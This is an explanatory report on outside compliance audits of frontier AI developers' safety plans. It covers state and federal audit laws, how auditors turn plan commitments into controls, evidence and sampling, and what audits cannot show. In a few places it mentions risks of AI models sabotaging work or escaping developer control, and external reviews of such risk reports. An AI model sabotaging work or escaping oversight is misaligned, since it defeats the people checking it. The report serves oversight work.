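# Third-party compliance audits of frontier AI safety plans: method, cost and the market for auditors

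## What a safety plan audit is and where the law requires one

A safety plan audit is an outside check of whether an AI developer keeps the promises in its published *safety plan*. The plan, which statutes call a "frontier AI framework", explains how the developer assesses and limits the risk that one of its models could help cause a disaster. The developers concerned train frontier models, the largest general-purpose AI models. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

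### What a plan promises, and what outsiders can see of it

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, calls its plan the Preparedness Framework. It lists dangerous capabilities, including help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and sets thresholds for each. OpenAI commits to having safeguards in place before it releases a model that has crossed a threshold.

Anyone can read that commitment, but an outsider cannot see whether staff ran the tests before or after the release, whether anyone senior read the results, or whether the released product has the same safeguard that the engineers tested. Developers publish reports on their models, but they write those reports themselves. The law firm Cooley's client note *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the Illinois audit with this reliance on the developer's own documents and self-reported compliance.

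Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers to describe in their plans how they approach ten topics. These include the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the mitigations that follow, the review before a model goes into use, the security of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), the response to safety incidents, and the risks from the developer's internal use of its models. The Act sets no capability threshold of its own and prescribes no particular safeguard, so two developers can both comply while promising very different things.

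### Compliance audits, adequacy assessments and bespoke evaluations

Suppose a plan promises that staff will test each new model before release for how much it could help someone make a biological weapon, and that the developer will not release a model that scores above a fixed threshold until a filter blocks such requests. Outsiders can assess that promise in quite different ways, and people loosely call all of them "audits".

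In a *compliance audit*, the auditor checks whether the developer did what it said it would do, without testing the model itself. The auditor looks for evidence such as the dated test record, the score, the name of the person who approved the release and the day the filter went live. Each piece of evidence relates to a *control*, a specific, checkable action or rule that a company uses to carry out a commitment.

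In an *adequacy assessment*, an outside assessor judges whether the plan's commitments are good enough for the risk. For example, a threshold may be too high, or a filter may stop careless users but not determined ones. The assessor has to judge how serious the danger is, and competent people will disagree about that.

A *bespoke evaluation* is a test designed and run for one particular model to assess its capabilities or safeguards. For example, evaluators might ask the model biology questions themselves or spend a few weeks trying to get past its filter. Their results can inform an adequacy assessment. If the plan promises such an evaluation, a compliance auditor may check that the developer commissioned it.

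A developer can pass a compliance audit with no findings because its plan sets a capability threshold so high that no model will reach it. An assessor judging whether the plan is adequate would object to it immediately.

Some bills separate these two jobs more clearly than others. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill whose text dates from 22 July 2026, has one section requiring an audit of compliance with the developer's own plan. Another section requires an assessment of whether the plan and its safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Compliance auditors do not have to make that judgment. An earlier version of California's SB 813 used one term for both jobs. As the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection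 Committee described that version, a "covered audit" could be either a check of compliance with state law or an assessment against an "advanced safety standard". The final text, available on the legislation tracker page *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), limits the term to audits of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law.

Audits also differ in their *assurance level*, which is how much confidence the conclusion should give. It depends on the auditor's access and how much work the auditor does. Neither Illinois nor the House bill sets a level. Both have the auditor determine whether the developer has "substantially complied" and refer the auditor to generally accepted practice.

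*Accreditation* means any official approval that an auditor needs or can seek, and it comes in forms of rising strictness:

1. Registration puts an auditor on an official list, usually in return for information about itself and adherence to some rules of conduct.
2. Designation is an agency's finding that an auditor has shown the expertise the agency asks for; auditors without it may still work.
3. Licensing makes the agency's permission a condition of doing the work at all.

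California now has a register of AI auditors under AB 1405, and SB 813 provides for the designation of auditors. CIO Dive reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed the two laws together. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would license auditors. SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act both use the term *independent verification organization* (IVO) for an auditor that a government has designated or licensed to assess AI risk. Illinois requires auditors to be competent and independent but does not require official approval.

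### How audit duties fell out of earlier bills

Before Illinois, attempts to require audits failed in California and New York. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have made developers hire an outside auditor every year, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. California later passed SB 53, and New York passed the RAISE Act. Both laws require large developers to publish a safety plan, but neither requires an audit. Advocates had pushed for an audit requirement in both, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

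The rest of the design survived, and Illinois adopted it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that SB 315 closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the two earlier laws, and that the mandatory audit is one of its few distinctive features. The audit is therefore an addition to a type of law that already applies to large developers, and most of those that Illinois covers should already have a plan because California requires one.

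### Who must hire an auditor, and from when

Of the three state laws, only Illinois's requires an audit. The House bill would create two audit duties, one for each of its tiers. California's SB 813 does not require anyone to hire an auditor. The White House accord of September 2026 is a voluntary commitment by six companies, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists its deadlines.

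| Text | Developers covered | What the outsider checks | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (law) | Model training above 10²⁶ operations; revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year | Compliance with Section 10 of the Act, including the developer's own plan; yearly | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying if later |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" tier (bill) | Model training above 10²⁶ operations; over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Compliance with the developer's own plan; yearly | One year after enactment, or 90 days after first qualifying if later |
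| FRONTIER Act, "very large" tier (bill) | The same compute; over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | In addition, the adequacy of the plan, governance, monitoring and mitigation; a report at least every six months | One year after the first licence for an IVO with free capacity, or 90 days after first qualifying if later |
| California SB 813 (law) | None; use is voluntary | Controls that compliance with state law requires | State agency must set designation rules by 1 January 2028 |
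| White House accord (voluntary) | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX | Whether controls, monitoring and detection work as intended | Auditor to be in place by 31 December 2026 |

#### Illinois SB 315

The Illinois Act covers only catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

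Law firms describe the scope of the audit in different ways. Levi and colleagues write of an annual audit of developers' "compliance", with no limit to one part of the Act. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* has the auditors "examining model risks and mitigations", and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) speaks of "safety audits of frontier AI models". The statutory words are narrower than any of these. Section 10(d) requires an audit "of compliance with the requirements of this Section", and Section 10 contains a definite set of duties:

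- to publish a safety plan, implement it and comply with it;
- to review the plan every year, and to publish any material change with a justification within 30 days;
- to publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model;
- to send the state's emergency management agency regular summaries of any assessment of risk from internal use;
- to make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the plan.

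Section 15 requires critical safety incidents to be reported within 72 hours, and Section 20 protects whistleblowers. The plain wording gives the auditor no mandate to check compliance with either section, and Section 10 does not require the auditor to test a model.

Section 17, however, suggests that the state audit was meant to cover incident reports. It lets a developer satisfy the Illinois law by complying with an equivalent federal law, provided that the federal law requires audits of the developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks and critical safety incident reporting" on terms at least substantially equivalent to those of Illinois. Section 10(d) imposes the audit duty, so its wording probably governs, but an auditor agreeing the scope of an engagement in 2028 has reason to raise the point.

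Most of the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and MultiState counts roughly a year and a half from the bill's passage to 2028 for building up auditing expertise. In the enacted text, however, the Illinois duty to have a plan begins on the same day as the audit duty, 1 January 2028. An auditor who starts early that year will therefore have almost no period of compliance with the Illinois duty to review. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the first audit. Once the developer receives the audit report, it has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy and to send the redacted report to the agency and the attorney general.

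A developer that fails to have the audit done risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The same penalties apply to a developer that breaks its own plan, so an audit report that finds material deviations gives an attorney general initial evidence for a case.

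#### The federal FRONTIER Act bill

The House bill measures size differently from Illinois, so the two would not cover all the same companies. A young developer with $100 million of revenue over three years and $2 billion of spending on AI would need a federal compliance audit but not an Illinois one. A company with $600 million of revenue a year and $500 million of AI spending over three years would need an Illinois audit but not a federal one, assuming both had trained a model above the compute line.

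The federal compliance audit would also cover less than the Illinois one. It would check compliance with the developer's own plan, but not with the related duties on transparency reports and public statements. However, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for the plans, so developers would have less freedom to make only weak commitments.

Each tier adds to the duties of the tiers below it, so a very large developer would need both the yearly compliance audit and a licensed IVO's continuing assessment of adequacy. The assessment requirement would take effect later than the audit requirement. If the Under Secretary took the full 180 days the bill allows for writing the licensing rules, no developer would have to retain an IVO until about a year and a half after enactment.

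Section 9 would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that place new substantive obligations on AI developers in frontier risk transparency, third-party auditing or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* gives SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of laws that Section 9 would block. If Congress passed the bill in this form before 2028, Illinois's audit requirement would end before any audits began. The ban on state duties has no delayed start, but the federal audit duty gives developers a year to comply, so there might be no audit duty for some months.

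#### California SB 813

Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, and CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) lists it as entering the statute book that day. Commentary that counts it among the failed bills is mistaken or out of date. The office of its sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes it as a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January. The state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them by the start of 2028. The law expressly does not require developers to engage an IVO or undergo an audit to operate in California. Developers still have some reason to volunteer, because an audit under a standard identified through the scheme is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system.

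#### The White House accord

President Donald Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that Trump called the approach "self-policing". Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers: each company runs technical controls on its models, an internal team checks that the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator also checks them, and an independent board committee receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems found. The accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a single method. Avani Desai, chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, criticised the arrangement in Fortune by asking who audits the auditors (*Schellman CEO*, 2026). Her firm sells accredited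 AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in the question.

The signatories agreed to deadlines when they met administration officials on 3 December. According to the White House statement carried by CNA, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have a board committee review compliance with the accord by 31 January 2027. CNA did not name an auditor.

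These engagements should therefore begin a year before any in Illinois, but the outsider's task is much less certain. Checking that controls work as intended is close to a compliance audit, while monitoring model safety could cover a wide range of work, including tests of the models. A signatory could hire an accounting firm to review its records or a laboratory to attack its models, and either would fit the words "auditor or evaluator".

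## How an auditor checks a developer against its own plan

A compliance auditor first agrees the scope with the developer, then turns the plan's commitments into controls and gathers evidence about each one. The auditor tests whether each control is well designed and whether it operated all year, grades the deviations, lets the company correct errors of fact, and issues an opinion. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) sets out the options at most of these steps. It is mainly for developers that volunteer for such a check, which it calls a "review" because audits tend to be more formal and to give more assurance. The paper proposes a method and does not report a real case, so it relies on experience from other fields, such as finance and cybersecurity.

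### Agreeing the scope

The auditor has to establish which documents to audit, and this may not be obvious. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes its safety plan as the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic explains in a footnote that where laws such as California's SB 53 define catastrophic risk in their own way, it addresses their requirements in "separate compliance frameworks". An auditor working under a state law would need those documents too.

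The auditor also needs to know which version of the plan applied on which day. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Until July, it had to share its unredacted Risk Reports, its regular assessments of the danger from its models, with all staff who hold regular clearance. Version 3.4 requires it to share them with at least 200 employees. If Anthropic has more than 300 staff with regular clearance, sending a report to only 300 of them would have been a deviation in June but would be compliant in August.

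Then the auditor separates commitments from everything else in the plan. Anthropic's policy includes recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone. The policy also provides for a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals that Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". The auditor should record a deviation if Anthropic stops publishing the Roadmap or reporting on its goals, but not if it misses a goal and says so.

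The two sides also agree on the period under audit, which staff and systems the auditor can reach, and how serious a deviation must be to change the auditor's opinion. A developer that volunteers for an audit can also choose its timing. Homewood and colleagues warn that a company free to pick any date may wait until its compliance looks good, and that fixed dates may lead staff to behave better just around the review. They also consider reviews triggered by events such as a model release, when that extra care would be most useful, though companies would resist anything that might delay a release. Illinois requires the developers it covers to be audited every year. Extra care in the weeks before an audit helps a company less if the auditor examines records from the whole year, because staff cannot honestly improve an approval made months earlier.

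### Turning commitments into controls

Most plans are written in sentences that an auditor cannot simply mark as met or unmet. Homewood and colleagues describe three ways to make these sentences testable, a process they call operationalization.

The cheapest method is to grade each commitment in the plan as written. If a plan says the company will seek internal and external feedback on a report about a model's capabilities, the auditor marks that commitment as met, partly met or not met. Readers can easily match the grades to the plan, but two competent auditors may disagree about how much feedback is enough.

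A control framework is more precise. The company, or a firm it hires, lists the outcome that each commitment is meant to achieve and then the controls that should produce it. Homewood and colleagues give the example of keeping a safety case accurate after release. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.) They list five controls:

- two named team members monitor the safety case;
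- the on-call engineer has a protocol for escalating incidents;
- product managers have a system for sorting user feedback;
- staff review the threat model every quarter;
- the team meets to check the safety case after each release.

The reviewer can answer yes or no to each of these.

The last option is a process maturity framework, which grades on a five-level scale how well a company runs a process. If the commitment is to forecast when models will reach dangerous capabilities, a company at level one does little or no forecasting. At level three, the usual target, it follows a fully described process consistently and uses the forecasts in management decisions. At level five, its forecasts consistently match those of the best human forecasters. Homewood and colleagues think the framework probably goes beyond a compliance review, since the company has to define several levels and only one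 of them corresponds to compliance.

A control framework suits a yearly audit best because it gives the auditor specific things to test and the developer specific things to fix. But if the developer writes the controls, it could cover only the easy parts of a commitment, and the auditor would still find that every control works. The auditor should therefore compare the controls with the plan, sentence by sentence, before testing anything.

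Auditors can borrow some of the format from existing catalogues. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers* pairs controls with steps for the auditor. Its steps on audit planning, for example, include interviewing the people who oversee model governance and checking that records of past audits show what the company did about the findings.

### Gathering evidence

Homewood and colleagues sort the possible evidence into four types and rate how confidential each source is.

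| Type | What it reveals | Examples | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | How the company intends to govern itself | Organisation charts, board minutes, signed management statements, interviews with senior executives | Public to medium |
| Procedural | How it puts those intentions into practice | Process documents, internal reports, approval emails, interviews with the staff who run a process | Low to medium |
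| Operational | What staff do from day to day | Staff interviews, meetings the auditor attends, message threads, walkthroughs of a task from start to finish | Low to high |
| Technical | How the models and the systems around them behave | Test results, monitoring dashboards, system logs, the reviewer's own tests, access to model weights | Mostly high |

Each type of evidence can correct the one above it. For example, an organisation chart may show that a manager is responsible for approving releases, and an email may show that she approved one on a Tuesday. An engineer then mentions in an interview that customers were already using the model by that time, and the system log confirms that it went live on Monday, the day before she approved it. An auditor who had seen only the chart and the board minutes would have missed this.

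Some evidence comes from outside the company. If a developer says it hired a laboratory to test a model, the auditor can ask the laboratory whether it did the work and when. This check is useful because the developer creates nearly all the other records itself.

#### Protecting sensitive information

Auditors may see details of security systems, unreleased models and training methods, and could leak them. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that arose through third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest precautions used in other sensitive industries. The company can log every file an auditor opens, give each auditor access only to what they need, and vet auditors much as it vets its own staff. For the most sensitive documents, it can provide a reading room, escort visitors and check devices in and out.

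*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a company could show some material only to part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement, and that AI systems could summarise or analyse material too sensitive to share directly. The auditor would then need some reason to trust the summary or analysis.

An auditor can often check compliance without seeing dangerous information. For example, to confirm that staff tested a model's knowledge of biological weapons before release, the auditor needs the test date, the score, the pass mark and the identity of the model, but usually not the questions and answers, which are the dangerous part.

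#### When employees hold back

Employees may also keep things from the auditor because they fear retaliation or believe that speaking up will change nothing. Homewood and colleagues point out that staff whose pay depends on the company's value have a shared interest in keeping quiet, and that a written record of a known but unaddressed danger could help prove negligence in a later lawsuit. Some will worry about breaking their confidentiality agreements. If staff expect an auditor to read their messages, they may move awkward conversations elsewhere.

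Homewood and colleagues recommend anonymous surveys, private interviews, protection for whistleblowers and a clear statement from management of what staff may tell the auditor. They also suggest bonuses for compliance and penalties for breaches. Anonymity is hard to guarantee when only three people ran a test. The auditor could make it harder for managers to work out where a finding came from by choosing the interviewees itself and speaking to more people than it needs to.

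Employees sometimes tell outside reviewers about problems that they have not shared with senior management. The company's internal complaints are also worth reading, since they may reveal problems too. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) cites a US Securities and Exchange Commission figure that in 75 percent of successful whistleblower cases in 2021, the person had first reported the problem internally.

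### A worked example: approving a Risk Report

Section 3.4 of Anthropic's policy sets out how the company must prepare and approve each Risk Report. Internal experts assess the risks and write a draft, and the company gathers internal feedback on weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the member of staff in charge of carrying out the policy, then receive the report and the feedback and decide whether the assessment is adequate. Once they approve it, they must "promptly share" their decision, the report and the internal feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governing body.

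The board and the Trust must also explicitly approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, meaning the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger that other companies' models already pose.

The table turns these steps into controls and adds two more from earlier in section 3, on how often reports appear and which test results they contain. The controls and suggested evidence are illustrative and do not come from Anthropic.

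| Control | Records to inspect | People to interview | What would count as a deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months | Publication dates, checked against an independent web archive | The person who manages the reports | A gap of more than six months |
| Each report includes capability and alignment test results for every model in scope | Deployment system's list of models in use; dated result files; model identifiers | Staff who ran the tests | A model with no results, or with results from a different version and no explanation |
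| Staff give feedback on the draft before approval | Comments with names and dates; the draft's version history | Several of the staff who commented | No comments, or comments dated after approval |
| The chief executive and the RSO approve the report after receiving the feedback | The message that sent them the report, with its attachments; both approvals | The RSO; the chief executive | A missing approval, or an approval given before the feedback arrived |
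| The board and the Trust promptly receive the decision, the report and the feedback | Delivery records; minutes of the next meetings | The board secretary; a trustee | Late delivery, or feedback left out |
| The board and the Trust approve any report that relies heavily on marginal risk | The report's reasoning; formal resolutions | A director; a trustee; the RSO | No resolution where the policy requires one |

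Suppose Anthropic published a report on 1 October. The policy lets the report describe the position on a date up to 30 days earlier, so the auditor looks at the models in use on 1 September. Four were in public use, and the files contain results for all of them, but one set carries the identifier of an earlier version, which engineers tested before the last round of training. The chief executive and the RSO approved the report on 18 September but did not receive the internal feedback until the 20th. The board received the report on the 24th without the feedback.

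The auditor now has three possible deviations to raise. Anthropic may have a good answer to the first, because the policy allows it to analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping. The timing of the approval is harder to explain, because it came before the feedback that was supposed to inform it.

The auditor has to interpret some words in the clause before applying them. "Promptly" could mean two days or a month, so the auditor and the company can agree on a limit, say five working days, before anyone looks at the delivery dates. If they cannot agree, the auditor can report that the commitment is too vague to test, which is a wider problem with safety plans. Anthropic also says it will "usually" seek feedback from outside experts, so one report without that feedback would not be a deviation, but a whole year without it would be.

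### Why the auditor does not need to test the model

The auditor in this example found all three problems without querying a model. The commitments require people at Anthropic to run tests, report the results, consider the feedback and make a decision, and all of these actions leave records.

Some promises depend on a test score, such as a promise to hold back a high-scoring model until a filter is in place. To check such a promise, the auditor compares the model's identifier in the test file with the one in the release record, to confirm that staff tested the version that customers later received, and then compares the dates. The auditor doesn't need to run the test again to see whether the score was reliable, because the developer promised to run the test and act on the result.

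Homewood and colleagues include tests by the reviewer among their technical sources, so a developer could choose to have them. Much of the other technical material already exists as records, such as test results and system logs, but the auditor still needs enough technical knowledge to read them. Someone who does not understand how an evaluation works could easily accept a file that looks complete but covers only half of the promised tests.

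### Testing whether a control works, and worked all year

A control can fail because of its design or because staff do not carry it out. To test the design, the auditor asks whether the control would fulfil the commitment if everyone followed it perfectly.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy requires that at least one board member receive any report of a breach that concerns the RSO's conduct. According to AIWI, the company's December 2025 policy sent such reports to Anthropic's president and all others to the RSO. Anthropic has since added more channels. An auditor could test whether the current system matches the current text by submitting a dummy complaint about the RSO and checking who receives it. If no board member does, the control has a design fault, even if nobody has ever made a real complaint of that kind.

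To test whether controls operated, the auditor looks at what happened over the whole period. Homewood and colleagues' example rubric has a single column for whether a control is "implemented", and they suggest that the reviewer test a random selection of controls for each objective. That is a reasonable start for a voluntary review, but a control marked as implemented in December may not have been in place earlier, so a yearly audit also needs to look at individual events from the other months.

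#### How many items to check

Some controls operate thousands of times a year, so the auditor can check only a sample. Anthropic's policy, for instance, allows trusted users to be exempted from the filters that block dangerous requests. Suppose a developer granted 2,000 such exemptions in a year and its rules require an employee to approve each one and record the reason. The auditor draws 59 at random and finds that all were properly approved.

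If 5 percent of all exemptions lacked approval, each random draw would have a 95 percent chance of being a good one. The chance of drawing 59 good ones in a row would be

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0485,

or slightly under 5 percent. If the true rate were higher than 5 percent, a clean sample would be even less likely. The auditor can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below 5 percent. With 58 items the figure is about 0.051, so 59 is the smallest sample that supports the claim.

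If the auditor samples 59 of 2,000 exemptions and finds none unapproved, the rate of unapproved exemptions could still be just below 5 percent, or almost 100 exemptions. To lower that limit to 1 percent, the auditor would need a sample of 299 with none unapproved. If one of the original 59 is unapproved, the limit rises to about 7.8 percent, and the auditor would need a sample of 93 with only that one unapproved to bring it back below 5 percent.

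The calculation also assumes that the auditor sampled from a complete list. If staff prepare the list, they may leave out exemptions granted informally over the phone. The auditor should take the list directly from the system that grants the exemptions and compare the total with another record, such as the number of accounts that currently bypass the filter.

Sampling makes little sense for the most important decisions, such as releases, because a developer makes few of them in a year and the auditor can check them all. If one of 12 releases skipped its safety review, an auditor who examined six at random would have an even chance of missing it. Each year, Anthropic's schedule produces only about two to four Risk Reports and its policy requires four updates to the board on reports of possible breaches, so the auditor can read all of those too.

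### Grading what went wrong

The auditor needs to distinguish minor deviations, such as a late form, from serious ones, such as a dangerous release. Homewood and colleagues mention a pass or fail for each commitment, and a scale with a middle grade for partial compliance. To judge how serious a deviation is, an auditor would also want to know how long it lasted, whether the company found it first, and whether it affected a decision about a model.

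Anthropic has published some real deviations that show how much they can differ. In October 2024 the company reviewed its own first year under the policy. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists four shortfalls:

- It completed its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks that the policy specified for testing a model's autonomy, without updating the policy, although the wording was ambiguous.
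- Some evaluations did not use basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- In one area, the evaluations were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy called for.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. An outside auditor might have graded them differently. The three-day delay could be found by comparing dates, and it probably did no harm. The missing techniques are more worrying, because a test that does not bring out a model's full ability may make the model look safer than it is. An auditor could find that gap by reading the test protocols, without running a test, but only if someone on the team knew what a good protocol contains.

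Anthropic responded to the delay in part by extending the interval from three months to six. The late evaluations would have been on time under the new text, so an auditor reviewing the following year would have had no deviation to report.

The auditor then combines the grades into a conclusion, which in Illinois is whether the developer "substantially complied". It would be sensible to agree in advance on what would rule that out, such as a release without a required safety review, because the developer is likely to dispute the criteria once it has seen the findings.

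### Correcting facts and publishing the opinion

The company should see the draft before the report is final. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors while preventing them from unduly influencing the conclusions. In the example above, Anthropic might show that the approval of 18 September covered only an early draft and that the final approval came on 22 September, after the feedback arrived. The auditor should then drop the finding. If Anthropic argued instead that the order of events did not matter, the auditor could report that view but should keep the finding.

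When an auditor publishes the changes to its review, readers can more easily judge whether the company put too much pressure on the auditor. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did this when it reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. Anthropic revised the report during the review, and METR published a review of each version, with an appendix on how the two reviews differed.

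The final opinion should identify the version of the plan, the period covered, the evidence and any deviations, and then give the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, and a summary or redacted copy to the public. They also want audit findings to state their assumptions and to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. Expiry matters less for a compliance opinion on a past year than for a claim that a model is safe today, but readers should still not treat an opinion on last year as evidence about a model released last week.

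Illinois requires developers to publish both a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report, but a company that volunteers for a review can disclose much less. The most limited options that Homewood and colleagues list are saying nothing and announcing only that a review took place. Technology companies often advertise a security certificate but show the underlying report only to people who sign a confidentiality agreement. Reviews by WANO, the nuclear industry's international association, are also confidential, though a plant may say that it has had one.

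Redactions can hide embarrassing findings as well as real secrets. If the auditor writes the public summary, the company has less opportunity to pick out the good news. The auditor could also comment on the redactions. Anthropic's policy already provides for this in a different kind of review, in which outside experts assess the reasoning in its Risk Reports. Those experts must say publicly whether they agree with the stated reasons for the redactions, without revealing the redacted material.

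### How thorough the check can be

Homewood and colleagues combine the choices into three packages. The Big Four in the table are the accounting firms Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm with an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm with several kinds of specialist |
| Evidence | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four types |
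| Method | Grade the plan's own sentences | A light control framework | A detailed control framework |
| Published | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| Shared privately | Nothing further | A summary, with key outsiders | Detailed results, with key outsiders |
| If the company falls short | No delay to its work | Delay some actions until it complies in a few key areas | Delay some actions until it complies in a wider set of key areas |
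| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

Companies can mix these, but some combinations do not work. A detailed list of controls is little use if the auditor sees only organisation charts and board minutes, because those rarely show whether a particular control operated. Paying an AI evaluation firm to read such documents would also waste money.

The minimalist version would do little to answer the questions that lead outsiders to want an audit. It could confirm that a developer has a safety committee and that the committee met, but probably not that a filter was running before a particular release. The middle version could often confirm this, since it includes approval records and interviews. To check it against the system logs, an auditor would need some of the technical evidence that Homewood and colleagues reserve for the comprehensive version.

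### Reviews that have taken place

There is no confirmed public example of a completed third-party compliance review of a frontier safety plan. Homewood and colleagues named two companies that had committed to commissioning one by 2025, Anthropic and the Abu Dhabi technology group G42.

In its current policy, Anthropic promises an outside review "on approximately an annual basis". The reviewer is to assess whether the company kept the policy's main procedural commitments, with a focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". This amounts to a compliance audit. The clause does not require Anthropic to publish the result or to announce that the review has happened. Anthropic's log of updates, last updated on 26 May 2026, includes the company's own review from 2024 but no result from a third party, though a third-party review may have taken place privately.

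AIWI mentions in passing that Anthropic informally shared information about the use of its whistleblowing system in an "RSP review with METR". AIWI does not say what the review covered, so this is weak evidence that METR carried out a compliance review.

METR has completed and published other reviews for Anthropic. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed Anthropic's argument that two of its models posed a very low risk of sabotage. The review of the Opus 4.6 report followed in March 2026. In May, METR (2026) published a review of one section of Anthropic's February Risk Report, on the danger that its models could automate research and development. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe was very low. The reviewers wrote in the updated version of METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that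 they did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion.

The reviews assessed whether Anthropic's reasoning was adequate, not whether the company had prepared and approved its reports as promised. But they show that a developer can give outsiders unpublished material and let them publish an unfavourable conclusion.

When G42 announced its plan, it made a similar promise to conduct internal governance audits and have annual external reviews to ensure compliance. It has since published its *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, which covers matters such as its governing bodies, risk assessments and attempts to break its own systems. The report is the company's own account, so it cannot replace an outside reviewer's opinion.

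More trials may follow. Brundage said in *The Launch of AVERI* that his organisation, which promotes audits of frontier AI developers, planned to run some pilots but was not trying to become the auditor itself.

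## What a compliance audit cannot show

A developer can pass a compliance audit while its models remain dangerous. Its plan may require too little, or the records the auditor receives may be missing something important. Its staff may also follow the plan faithfully but use tests that miss the danger.

### Weak plans

A law that punishes developers for breaking their own plans also gives them a reason to promise less. In *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, Josephine Schwab argues that enforcement of the New York law will reward plans that keep the risk of a non-compliance finding low, even if they do little about catastrophic risk. An audit requirement would strengthen the incentive to promise less, because it would make broken promises more likely to be discovered.

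Illinois's maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation would hardly trouble the largest developers. The U.S. House bill also sets a maximum of $1 million, but counts each day of a continuing violation separately. A developer that promised to run a certain test on every model it uses internally, but used one for 60 days without running the test, could face a penalty of up to $60 million. If its lawyers had changed "will run" to "may run" before publication, it would have faced no penalty for the same conduct.

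Developers also face pressure to make firm commitments. Homewood and colleagues expect compliance reviews to reassure customers and governments, but a plan that only lists what a developer "may" do would give them little reassurance. Schwab gives no example of an AI developer weakening its plan to avoid a finding, and mandatory audits have not yet begun, so it is too early to know which pressure is stronger.

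#### Minimum contents

Regulators could set a minimum for what a plan must promise. The House bill would require the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to set minimum requirements for plans within 180 days and review them every year. The requirements would have to cover topics such as how a developer sets its risk thresholds, decides whether to use a model internally and brings in third parties to check its safeguards.

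The bill does not specify how demanding the rules must be. The rules could require every plan to name a threshold, a test and a deadline for running the test, which would rule out wording such as "may run". A developer could still choose a threshold that no model will ever reach. To prevent that, the Under Secretary would have to cap the threshold, and so decide how much risk is acceptable.

#### Published reasons for changes

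Illinois and the House bill both give a developer 30 days to publish a justification for any material change to its plan. This makes it harder to weaken a plan quietly, but does not stop a developer that is willing to defend the change in public. The requirement also does not apply to a plan that was weak from the start, because nobody has to justify the first version.

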